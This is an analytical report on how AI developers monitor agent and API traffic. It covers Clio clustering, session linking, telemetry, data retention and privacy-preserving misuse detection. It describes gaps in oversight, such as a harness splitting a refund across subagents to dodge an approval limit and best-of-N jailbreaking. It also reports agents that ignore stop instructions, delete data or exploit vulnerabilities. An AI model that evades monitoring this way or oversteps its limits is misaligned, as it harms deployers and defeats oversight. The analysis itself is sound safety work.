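To make sense of traffic on this scale, Anthropic groups similar records and gives its analysts descriptions of the groups. Its best-documented tool for this is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works in six steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and records attributes such as the topic, leaving out private details. Ordinary code computes simpler attributes, such as the number of turns.
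2. Another program turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings lie close together. A method called k-means then sorts them into groups. It assigns each description to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
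4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again with instructions to omit private information.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad headings such as "writing assistance" down to narrow tasks. Analysts browse it as a tree or a map, and can colour the groups by features such as how often the model refused.

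Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them under the right heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the groups that reached analysts contained private data. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost only about $49.

The 94% figure measures how well Clio sorts conversations by subject. A refund an employee had forbidden and one the employee had approved would both belong under "process customer refunds", so Clio could score perfectly on this test without telling them apart.

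Grouping conversations exposes some misuse that no single conversation reveals. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, and banned them. To ban them, its staff must have been able to trace the pattern back to the accounts. This suggests anonymity applies differently in safety work, and Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* promises automatic anonymisation specifically for research and for studying overall use.

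The 2024 results came from users of Claude's free and Pro plans and excluded API customers. The 2026 study applied the same kind of grouping to API traffic, which is where other companies' harnesses send their requests.

### Why rare harnesses disappear

Clio should hide a case like the refund agent, because Clio's definition of private information covers small organisations as well as people. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of a business with 15 staff. The 2026 study also excluded any group with too few distinct tool calls or customers, so a task that only a few companies give to Claude could not appear in its results.

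Even without this rule, an unusual harness could easily go unnoticed. One whose calls made up a millionth of Anthropic's traffic would appear about once in a random sample of this size, and would have a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If its calls did appear, the method might place them in a larger group. A reckless refund agent grouped with thousands of careful ones would only slightly raise the average risk score for refunds.

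FoloToy's Kumma is an example of the problem, although it ran mainly on a different developer's model. It was an unusual product from a single company, so a study that reports only what many customers have in common would have had to leave it out. To find such cases, a developer needs to examine individual accounts or run automated checks on each request. Both intrude more on customers' privacy than grouping does.

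### Joining requests into sessions

The biggest gap in the 2026 study is that Anthropic had "no reliable way" to link separate API requests into sessions. Anthropic could classify a refund call together with the history in that request, but could not reconstruct how an agent's actions combined over a longer period.

Most harnesses resend the conversation with each request, so a server could match requests by their shared text. Servers already do something similar for prompt caching, which reuses work on recently processed text to save computation.

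Matching requests by their shared text works well for a short conversation in one loop but fails in the cases that matter most. Compaction replaces the shared text with a summary. A subagent, a second copy of the model that the harness starts for part of the task, may receive only new instructions. Some requests in a session may also go to a different developer. These obstacles are likely, but Anthropic doesn't list them. It says only that it has limited visibility into how customers design their agents.

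Suppose a harness issues the $80 refund without waiting for an employee by splitting it in two and giving each half to a separate subagent. Each request shows an ordinary $40 refund, below the limit, and neither refers to the other. A person who saw the whole session would notice the evasion immediately.

A deployer could make its requests easy to link by attaching the same session number to every request in a session. But an API developer would have to persuade thousands of customers to do this correctly, and a careless or dishonest customer could omit the number or reuse it. Linking requests would also give the developer a much fuller record of each customer's business. Anthropic calls for companies to work together on methods that preserve privacy. The developer also can't link requests it has already deleted, so linking depends on how long it keeps them.

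### What whole sessions reveal

Anthropic can link requests in Claude Code because it wrote the harness. This lets it study how long agents work, when people intervene and how users' habits change, none of which it could measure across its API.

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across Anthropic's model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of the increase.

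Session data also changed how Anthropic interpreted one safeguard, users' approval of individual actions. New users let Claude Code run without these approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that many users stop checking each action in advance and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Single tool calls would have shown only that approvals became rarer, which on its own looks like growing carelessness.

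Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic warns that the questions may not come at the right moments.

Default settings affect such figures. When Anthropic did the study, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. By September 2026, Anthropic had made a more independent "auto mode" the default on three subscription plans (Willison, 2026). A later rise in unapproved actions could therefore reflect the new default. Anthropic would know about that change because it made it, but it wouldn't know when a customer had made the same change to their own harness.

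Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. But both studies describe a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming, where users can run the result and see if it works. Customers who supervise a model's work on refunds or medical records may behave quite differently.

### What Claude Code and Codex report by default

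The developer of a harness can also program it to send telemetry, which is usage data sent separately from requests to the model. The table shows the main kinds sent by the two best-known coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. The information on Claude Code comes from Anthropic's *Data usage* and *Monitoring usage*, and the information on Codex comes from OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* and Vaughan's *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (2026).

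| Harness and data | Recipient | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: speed, reliability and usage patterns, without code or file paths | Anthropic | On with Anthropic's API; generally off with Bedrock, Vertex and Foundry |
| Claude Code: error logs | Sentry, an error-tracking company | On with Anthropic's API; off with those three |
| Claude Code: full conversation, including code | Anthropic | Only when a user runs the feedback command, which is off with those three, or agrees to share the conversation after a prompt to rate the session |
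| Claude Code: name of any website the agent is about to fetch | Anthropic | On with every route |
| Codex: usage analytics | OpenAI | On unless the user or employer switches it off |
| Codex: feedback | OpenAI | Only when a user submits it |
| Both: detailed activity logs in the OpenTelemetry format | The customer's own systems | Off until the customer sets it up |

Users can turn off each kind of reporting to the developer, and an employer can disable Codex's analytics for all its staff. This removes the extra information about how the harness is performing, but prompts and code still reach Anthropic or OpenAI when the model runs on their servers.

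Before Claude Code fetches a page, it sends the site's name to Anthropic, which compares it with a list of unsafe sites. This happens even if the model request goes to Amazon, so Anthropic can learn which sites an agent tries to visit without receiving the conversation. Anthropic doesn't get the full address or the page, and the user can turn the check off.

Telemetry can also cover some of what a request leaves out. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) added an event to Codex's public code that reports when a hook runs. The event identifies the conversation and turn and records whether the hook completed, failed, stopped or blocked the action. If the shop had built its agent on Codex and written the $50 rule as a hook, OpenAI could learn that a hook had blocked an action in a particular turn. The event has no field for the amount or the reason.

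OpenAI also made Codex label its requests to the model as coming from a user's session or a subagent, which would help with the split refund. These additions cover only part of what happens in a session, but an ordinary API customer's harness sends none of them unless somebody builds an equivalent.

The most detailed records go to the customer. Both companies let organisations export logs of agent activity to their own systems, though Codex leaves out the text of prompts by default. If the shop had turned these logs on, it might therefore have far better evidence than the developer after a failure.

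### The dispute over other companies' harnesses

In January 2026, people argued publicly about who may run a harness. Anthropic sells flat-price monthly subscriptions that cover its own products, including Claude Code. Some users had connected these subscriptions to other harnesses, such as the open-source coding agent OpenCode, which identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, and Anthropic blocked them.

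VentureBeat reported that Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, explained the block by saying that unauthorised harnesses caused bugs and patterns of use that Anthropic could not properly diagnose, and that users often blamed the model when these harnesses failed. This is believable, because a different harness doesn't send Claude Code's performance data or error logs, so Anthropic would have had to work out the fault from the requests alone. Judging from requests can be unreliable. During the block, Anthropic's abuse filters banned some accounts by mistake, and the company had to restore them.

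Telemetry also has commercial value. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients* defends the cutoff partly on the grounds that Anthropic gets useful information from Claude Code in return for the discount, such as which suggestions users accept and reject. On this view, subscribers who used another harness got the discount without supplying that information.

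Critics saw the block as an attempt to keep customers inside Anthropic's products. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called it "very customer hostile". In February, Anthropic's documentation said that using a subscription login in any other product or tool would break its terms. After another round of complaints, the company said nothing was changing, according to *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* by Engineer's Codex.

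The argument grew in April, when Anthropic stopped subscriptions from covering OpenClaw and said it would extend the rule to all third-party harnesses. The email to subscribers, which firloop posted in *Tell HN* on the forum Hacker News, no longer mentioned diagnosis and said these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". Users could still connect OpenClaw to Claude, but had to pay for what they used.

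The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimates that one OpenClaw agent running all day could use computing worth $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices. The most expensive individual subscription cost $200 a month. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and announced the cutoff on X, as saying that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools."

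One commenter on Hacker News objected that subscriptions already had five-hour and weekly limits, and that Claude Code could run around the clock too. The commenter argued that if capacity were the concern, Anthropic could have lowered the limits for everyone. Another replied that the limits work only because most people stay well below them, and that an agent that runs constantly doesn't.

Prompt caching is a better reason for Anthropic to have removed outside harnesses from its subscription plans. Anthropic's own harnesses arrange their requests so that servers can reuse earlier work, and many outside harnesses did this poorly, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026). The same amount of text could therefore cost Anthropic more when it came from OpenClaw. But Anthropic could have kept inefficient harnesses in the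 plan and counted their usage more heavily against a subscriber's allowance.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, made the strongest accusation. The Next Web reported his claim that Anthropic had copied popular features into its own closed harness and then shut out open-source tools. Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, and critics noticed the timing. His move can't have started the policy, because Anthropic's first block came in January, but it may have influenced how Anthropic applied the policy to OpenClaw.

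The evidence suggests that cost was the main reason for the restriction. The restriction also favoured Anthropic's own products, which the company had little reason to regret. Better visibility explains much less, because anyone could keep using OpenClaw with an API key, which brought Anthropic more money but no more telemetry. If the decisive problem had been that Anthropic couldn't diagnose outside harnesses, it would have had to restrict them on its API as well.

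The rules have changed several times since. In May, Anthropic announced separate monthly credits for outside harnesses and automated use, but paused the plan on June 15, the day it was due to begin. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that third-party apps still draw on subscription limits for now. But Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* reported in July that Pi, another coding harness, still incurred extra charges when it logged in directly with a subscription. This may be because Pi uses its own loop, while some other apps run on Anthropic's toolkit. If so, subscribers now have a financial reason to choose harnesses that contain Anthropic's code.

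## Data retention and monitoring across requests

When a harness splits an $80 refund between two subagents, the developer can detect the split only by comparing the two requests, which requires a stored copy of at least one of them. If the developer's server discards every prompt and reply as soon as it has answered, automated checks can still examine each request as it arrives, but nobody can review the requests a week later when the shop complains.

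Many deliberate attacks are also easier to recognize across requests than within a single one. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes small changes to the same prompt and resubmits it hundreds of times, needing only one version to get through. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The attack is unmistakable when all 300 requests from the account are seen together, even though any one of them may look like just an odd question.

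Agents add to the problem because their work spans many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A harness failure can also span many requests, as when compaction drops an employee's instruction long before the agent breaks it.

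### Ordinary terms and zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. These logs may contain prompts, replies and the results of automated classifiers, according to OpenAI's API documentation. Some features also store data they need to function. The Responses API keeps replies for 30 days unless the customer switches storage off, and the Conversations API keeps a conversation until the customer deletes it. On default terms, OpenAI could therefore hold about a month of the refund agent's history.

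Customers can apply to OpenAI for zero data retention, which keeps their prompts and replies out of the abuse logs and forces the storage setting off. Some features don't qualify and may still store data. Anthropic approves similar arrangements for some enterprise API customers, with exceptions for complying with the law and combating misuse.

Despite its name, zero data retention lets developers keep some data. Automated checks still run on each request, and Anthropic keeps their results even after it has discarded the text. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, describes zero data retention as one name for several separate promises, each with its own conditions.

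When OpenAI's server compacts a conversation with storage switched off, it keeps no data from the operation. If compaction drops a safety rule from the conversation of a customer with zero data retention, OpenAI will have neither the full history nor the shortened one to investigate the harness failure.

### Anthropic's rule of June 9

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, which it calls "covered models", on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list, so customers with zero data retention can keep using it under their existing terms.

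Most customers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their prompts and replies. The rule affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention. They had to turn retention on in at least one workspace or do without the new models.

Anthropic's reason was that these models are useful to attackers and that some attacks are visible only across many requests. It later added that criminals sometimes use credentials stolen from legitimate business customers, and that this misuse is hard to detect without a record of normal use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* denies that the company wanted the data for training and says the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission.

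The terms on who may read the stored text have loosened since June. The original June version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed employees to see a conversation only if Anthropic's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers had to use tools that prevented copying and downloading, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. The current version keeps the small group and the log but no longer mentions the restricted tools. It also gives a flag for "potential harm" as an example of when a review can happen, rather than as one of only two permitted reasons.

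Anthropic may have edited the page carelessly, and there is no evidence that its reviewers now read more. The current documents also conflict on when Anthropic may keep text for longer than 30 days. One requires a flag from an automated system, while the other requires a safety investigation.

### Where the clouds keep the data

Anthropic doesn't get the data from every platform, even when a rule applies to the model on all of them. Amazon, for example, offers Claude in two ways. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the stored text as it does for its own API, while with Amazon Bedrock, the text stays with Amazon.

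Bedrock customers choose among retention modes that AWS's *Data retention* ranks from least to most permissive.

| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| none | No storage |
| default | Whatever storage the model's own terms require, with nothing going to the model's developer |
| aws_review | Storage, and reading by Amazon's staff if the model's developer requires human review |
| provider_data_share (legacy) | Sharing with the model's developer, a permission Amazon does not currently use |

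Bedrock rejects requests to the Fable models from accounts with a setting stricter than "aws_review". Under that setting, Amazon keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days and may read them. Anthropic makes this human review a condition of access but doesn't receive the text.

The last mode is left over from an earlier design. Its name and its place at the top of the ranking show that customers who chose it agreed to let Amazon pass their content to a developer such as Anthropic. Amazon now says it does not share content with developers "today" and recommends "aws_review" to new customers. Customers who already chose the old mode can keep it and still use the Fable models.

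Anthropic has also changed what it tells customers about where data retained through Bedrock stays, from "your AWS environment" in June to "in AWS" now. The new wording is more accurate, since Amazon's staff can read the text there and a customer might not consider such a place its own environment. Anthropic made the same change for Google Cloud, where retained data stays with Google.

Microsoft Foundry customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription, and a customer whose subscription has zero data retention must create another to use the covered models. Because Foundry sends requests to Anthropic's infrastructure, Anthropic probably holds the stored text, though its retention terms don't state this explicitly.

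If a bank runs its harness through Bedrock, Anthropic's rule creates a month-long record that Anthropic can't read. Amazon's reviewers could notice that an agent keeps ignoring its instructions, but AWS's published terms describe no procedure for telling Anthropic.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system that compares a customer's requests over time without letting OpenAI's staff read them (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The steps below are based on that announcement and Convective's summary of OpenAI's technical guide. They use the example of a hypothetical bank that runs an agent like the shop's.

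1. The bank's harness sends a request and the model replies. OpenAI's existing classifiers check this exchange by itself.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for a closer look, or a sampling policy happens to select it, the system encrypts the prompt and the reply.
3. The system writes the encrypted record to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where it expires after 30 days. The bank must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a note of the location, but no copy.
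4. Automated software reads related records together and looks for signs of misuse.
5. If it finds any, OpenAI receives a category and a severity, and the bank receives a full alert.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The bank investigates with its own records and can send OpenAI some of the content if it wants to appeal.

If the bank manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. The automated software presumably needs the bank's key as well, so the bank has to trust the software to do only what OpenAI says it does.

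OpenAI has also kept the right to use two stricter arrangements. In the first, it withdraws zero data retention from a customer for specific models, after written notice, and stores encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. No human reviews these logs unless the law requires it. In the second, which is for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI staff may read content that its classifiers flag. The August promise that nobody at OpenAI sees flagged content therefore applies only in the normal case.

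### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, less than two weeks later, on September 1. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers to let businesses with strict privacy obligations use the covered models without giving Anthropic a month of their data.

The harness's prompts and the model's replies go into cloud storage that the customer controls. Once they are there, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy. The customer encrypts this data with its own keys, decides who has access and keeps an audit log. Anthropic's automated software then examines a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone is using stolen credentials.

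When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer can collect it from its storage or through an API and feed it into the tools its security team already uses. The case contains no prompts or replies, so the customer's staff must look those up in their own records. For customers on Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its systems.

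Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are each optional, so two customers in the same programme can have quite different protection. Anthropic doesn't charge for these options, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Stored content | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sample includes | Prompts and replies, apparently without sampling |
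| Location | The customer's storage; OpenAI's own in some arrangements | The customer's storage, if it chooses this option |
| Keys | The customer's key can be required to decrypt | The customer's, if it chooses this option |
| Result for the customer | A full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or replies |
| Result for the developer | Category and severity | Not set out in the announcement, which describes flags going directly to the customer |
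| Human review | By the customer | By the customer |

### How far the two systems have got

OpenAI promised to begin its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. According to Convective, the rollout began in phases on September 22. The white paper appears to be out as well, because OpenAI's API documentation now refers readers to the paper's Appendix A for details of the encrypted logs. The documentation also now lists zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option, but customers need to set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

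Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Only eligible organisations can take part. The system works with Anthropic's own platform, both of Amazon's services and Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Classifiers still checked each request as it arrived, but Anthropic had no stored text in which to look for patterns across requests. Anthropic made this exception in the same September announcement in which it argued that checking interactions separately and then discarding them "is not sufficient". The risk may be tolerable, because Anthropic can choose customers it knows and trusts. But this doesn't protect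 against a criminal using a trusted customer's stolen credentials, one of the cases Anthropic gave as a reason for retention.

### Who should hold the evidence

OpenAI presented its system as an alternative to Anthropic's June rule. Without naming Anthropic, it said that customers could use some recent models only if they let the provider keep sensitive content, and that many organisations couldn't accept this because of their security obligations or their promises to clients. Anthropic heard similar objections from its own customers. A company that gives its data to a new vendor may have to notify all its clients and rewrite contracts, and some companies hold legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports that only certain people may read.

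Banks had a large part in the design. Scott DePasquale, who heads a risk centre for large US financial institutions, said that eight of its members worked out with Anthropic "who holds the data, who holds the keys" and when a person may look at the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. In Anthropic's announcement, Wells Fargo praises an arrangement in which the bank keeps its data and Anthropic runs the detection. Statements in a company's own announcement will be favourable, but they show which terms these customers had been missing.

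Anthropic also had commercial reasons to compromise. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that most of the company's revenue comes from businesses and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Non-enterprise subscribers, who had less bargaining power, remained under the June rule.

In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, described the disagreement as one about evidence. He said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. With its September system, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position, at least for customers who qualify.

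Gogia's main doubt is about verification. Serious misuse is rare, so even a good classifier will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 sessions in a million involve real misuse, and a classifier catches 9 of them but also flags one in every thousand innocent sessions. It would then raise about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than 1% would be correct. Someone has to read the flagged conversations to find the nine, and under both systems that is the customer. Gogia concludes that zero data retention shifts the work of investigating misuse to the customer but doesn't remove it.

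Anthropic accepts that human reviewers are useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. It argues that the customer's own staff should do the reviewing, because they have the necessary training and clearance. This works when the culprit is a rogue employee or an intruder, whom the customer wants to catch, but works badly when the customer itself is responsible for the misuse. OpenAI can still suspend such a customer based on a category and a severity, but its staff can't first read the conversation to check whether the classifier was right.

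Better engineering could answer some of these doubts. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, proposes encryption, confidential computing (which processes data in a protected part of a chip) and remote attestation (which lets an outsider check what software is running there). These would give customers stronger grounds for trust than a written policy. But Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because customers have to check each new version of the monitoring software.

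### What an alert reveals about a harness

Both companies built these systems mainly to find people who misuse a model, and most harness failures don't look like misuse. Neither company has described a category that would clearly include refunds an agent issued after compaction removed an instruction from its context.

They do cover some cases where the agent itself goes wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a system that keeps acting after being told to stop. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's monitoring can help identify agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a software vulnerability to get into an internal database. Such monitoring might have caught the agent that kept deleting Summer Yue's email after she told it to stop.

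Even then, the developer would learn little about the cause. Suppose OpenAI received a high-severity alert in a category meaning "continued after a stop instruction". The harness might have held the user's message back until the current task finished, compaction might have removed the message, or the model might have read it and carried on. The first two are faults in the harness and the third is a fault in the model, but all three could produce the same category and severity.

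The customer can tell them apart much more easily. It can check the stored exchanges to see whether the stop message reached the model before the next action. If the message never arrived, the harness's logs may show where it got stuck. The customer can also inspect the code behind the tools.

But OpenAI's sampling may limit what the customer finds. A classifier wouldn't refer a request just because it contained an employee's harmless instruction. If the system sampled one request in a hundred at random, it would have a one in 10,000 chance of storing both this request and a particular later one. The real sampling rate could be very different, and the policy might select related requests together. Still, a customer that wants to investigate harness failures would do better to keep its own complete logs than to rely on records designed for detecting misuse. Gogia likewise says that Private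 Safety Processing isn't a forensic record and that OpenAI never claimed it was.

The 30-day limit also matters because people can take longer than that to notice a quiet failure. Anthropic took about two months to find and report the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. If a bank discovered wrong refunds after a similar delay, the monitoring records would have expired unless someone had saved them.

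A developer could still learn from alerts in aggregate. If reports of agents ignoring stop instructions rose across hundreds of customers on the day OpenAI released a new model, the model would be the likely cause, whereas if they rose at only one customer, that customer's harness would be the first thing to check. This comparison requires only the category, date and account of each alert. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that it analyses alerts this way, and for Claude on Bedrock and Google Cloud, Anthropic would first have to get the counts from the companies that run the monitoring.

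Unlike the bank, the small shop probably has no security team to investigate alerts and no zero data retention agreement, so its requests remain in the developer's ordinary logs for up to 30 days. If a classifier flags one of those requests, the developer's staff may be able to read the system prompt, the tool definitions and the history. They would have to ask the bank for the same text, and the bank could refuse.

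## What usage policies ask of deployers

A developer would depend less on the bank's goodwill if its contract required customers to describe their harnesses and report failures. The developer could ask for this in the usage policy and commercial terms that every API customer accepts. The existing documents prohibit many things and require deployers to tell their users a few things, but they require deployers to tell the developer very little.

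OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12. Both ban weapons development, fraud, breaking into other people's computers and the sexual exploitation of children, among other things. These bans concern what people use the model for, so a deployer can obey all of them with a badly built harness. For example, if a shop's agent issued refunds after compaction removed an employee's instruction, the shop probably didn't violate either policy's bans.

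Anthropic's policy requires any chatbot or agent that communicates directly with the public to disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each chat or in the product's interface. OpenAI's policy has no such general rule, though it bans deceit and impersonation and forbids deployers from suggesting that the AI holds a professional licence.

Deployers have far fewer duties to inform the developer. OpenAI requires approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for services that give third parties direct access to its models. The May 2025 version of its Services Agreement also requires accurate account information and prompt notice of unauthorised access. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such terms, lists a newer version effective from January 2026. Anthropic's policy asks, but does not require, people to report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs. Neither usage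 policy requires a shop to tell the developer that its agent refunded the wrong customers, nor does the list of customer obligations in the 2025 agreement.

Google's December 2024 Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bars automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment and healthcare unless a human supervises them. Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model, bans a list of uses and requires deployers to display "Built with Llama" and disclose known dangers to users. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users must request a separate licence from Meta. A company running Llama on its own machines can comply with these terms without telling Meta anything about its harness.

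### Rules that reach into the harness

A few rules constrain the software around the model. The most detailed is in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which requires human review in eleven areas, including medical advice, credit, hiring and insurance. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. Deployers must also clearly tell the person affected that AI was involved.

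Suppose an insurer builds an agent to handle claims. Anthropic exempts some decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual from human review, so the harness may pay a claim in full without review where the law allows. It must hold rejections for a qualified employee to review, along with reduced payments, which Anthropic doesn't count as wholly favourable. In effect, the policy specifies part of the harness's permission model, much as the shop's $50 rule does.

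OpenAI bans the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". This covers actions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other important interests, and insurance is one of the listed areas. The policy doesn't exempt favourable decisions or specify who is qualified to review them. An insurer that switches its agent from Claude to GPT may therefore have to change its approval step too.

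Neither rule seems to apply to the refund agent. Refunds are not among Anthropic's eleven areas, and refunding $35 for a kettle is unlikely to count as a high-stakes action under OpenAI's policy. If the agent ran on Claude, the shop would still have to tell customers they were talking to an AI.

Anthropic's strictest engineering rule applies when Claude autonomously takes physical actions. Anthropic added these controls in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). If Claude directs a robot arm that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The arm must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output, must enforce limits on speed, force or reach, so a system prompt asking Claude to move slowly would not be enough.

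Anthropic requires deployers to put independent limits on a robot arm that could bruise a worker, but has no comparable rule for software agents, even one that could delete a company's database. Its guideline on agents makes deployers responsible for whatever their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, but doesn't specify any control. The difference is understandable because physical injury is worse than most data loss and machinery has established safety practices to borrow from, but requiring independent confirmation before irreversible deletions would have addressed the PocketOS case directly.

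OpenAI forbids products used by minors from exposing them to graphic sexual or violent content or engaging in sexual or violent roleplay with them. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the latest changes on minors as clarifications. Anthropic requires products serving minors to follow a separate set of guidelines. OpenAI's rules state the result a toymaker must achieve and let the toymaker choose the filter, so OpenAI can say that FoloToy broke them without ever knowing what filter the bear had.

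OpenAI promises to cover API customers' liabilities if a third party claims that the model's output infringes its intellectual property. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, a customer loses this protection if it disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant filtering or safety features. This gives deployers a financial reason to leave those features on, but OpenAI would learn whether they had done so only if a copyright or similar dispute arose.

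### What a developer learns before granting access

OpenAI used to ask more of deployers, who in early 2022 had to submit their applications for review, according to the changelog at the end of its usage policies. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making them wait for approval. On November 9 it stopped requiring registration and said it would instead use "a combination of automated and manual methods to monitor for policy violations." From then on, OpenAI learned about most products mainly from their traffic.

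Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has again required prior review and approval, but only for companies that run a "model-access intermediary platform", such as a router that passes customers' requests to a choice of models. These companies must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement, according to a brief Jiemian News report of October 22. The rule could help when a suspended customer tries to come back through a reseller. But it doesn't cover an application merely because OpenAI's models power its features, so the shop, the insurer and most other companies that build harnesses are exempt.

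Developers ask many more questions when a customer wants capabilities that could help an attacker. OpenAI's programme for this is Trusted Access for Cyber, and the Romanian version of its application page, *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, includes the legal terms in English. An applicant identifies its organisation, explains how it will use the models and has an official identity document checked. Unlike ordinary customers, it must tell OpenAI in writing if anything on the form changes, and must report immediately if it suspects that someone is using the access for an unapproved purpose.

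However, OpenAI learns little from the programme about products, especially agents that deal with the public. A customer may use its access only for approved security work by its own staff, and may not pass the capabilities on to others without OpenAI's written consent, so OpenAI learns mostly about customers' internal security teams.

Anthropic runs similar programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. In 2026 it also began asking some Claude users to verify their identity, according to a saved Diffchecker comparison of its help page, *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*.

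Much of what developers collect in these ways is only the customer's word:

| Information | Who must supply it | How far the developer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Account and billing details | Every paying customer | A working payment method confirms that someone can pay, but not what the product does |
| Intended use | Applicants to special programmes | A declaration, which OpenAI may ask the applicant to clarify |
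| Identity of the person applying | Applicants to OpenAI's cyber programme; some Claude users | OpenAI's programme checks an official document |
| Tools, permissions and approval steps | Nobody, as a general rule | No routine check |

An identity check helps a developer exclude known criminals and makes it harder for a banned customer to return. It can't show whether an honest customer's harness works. PocketOS's founder could have passed any such check, and would probably have declared in good faith that the token could only manage web domains, though the agent later used it to delete the database.

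### How developers enforce the rules

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes the usual enforcement sequence. Classifiers, reasoning models, lists of known bad material and outside reports flag suspect content, which staff may then review. OpenAI can issue a warning, limit the account or close it, depending on how serious the violation is and whether it has happened before. The customer can appeal. Anthropic can also slow an account down, and under its policy, triggering an automatic block doesn't by itself mean that a customer has broken a rule.

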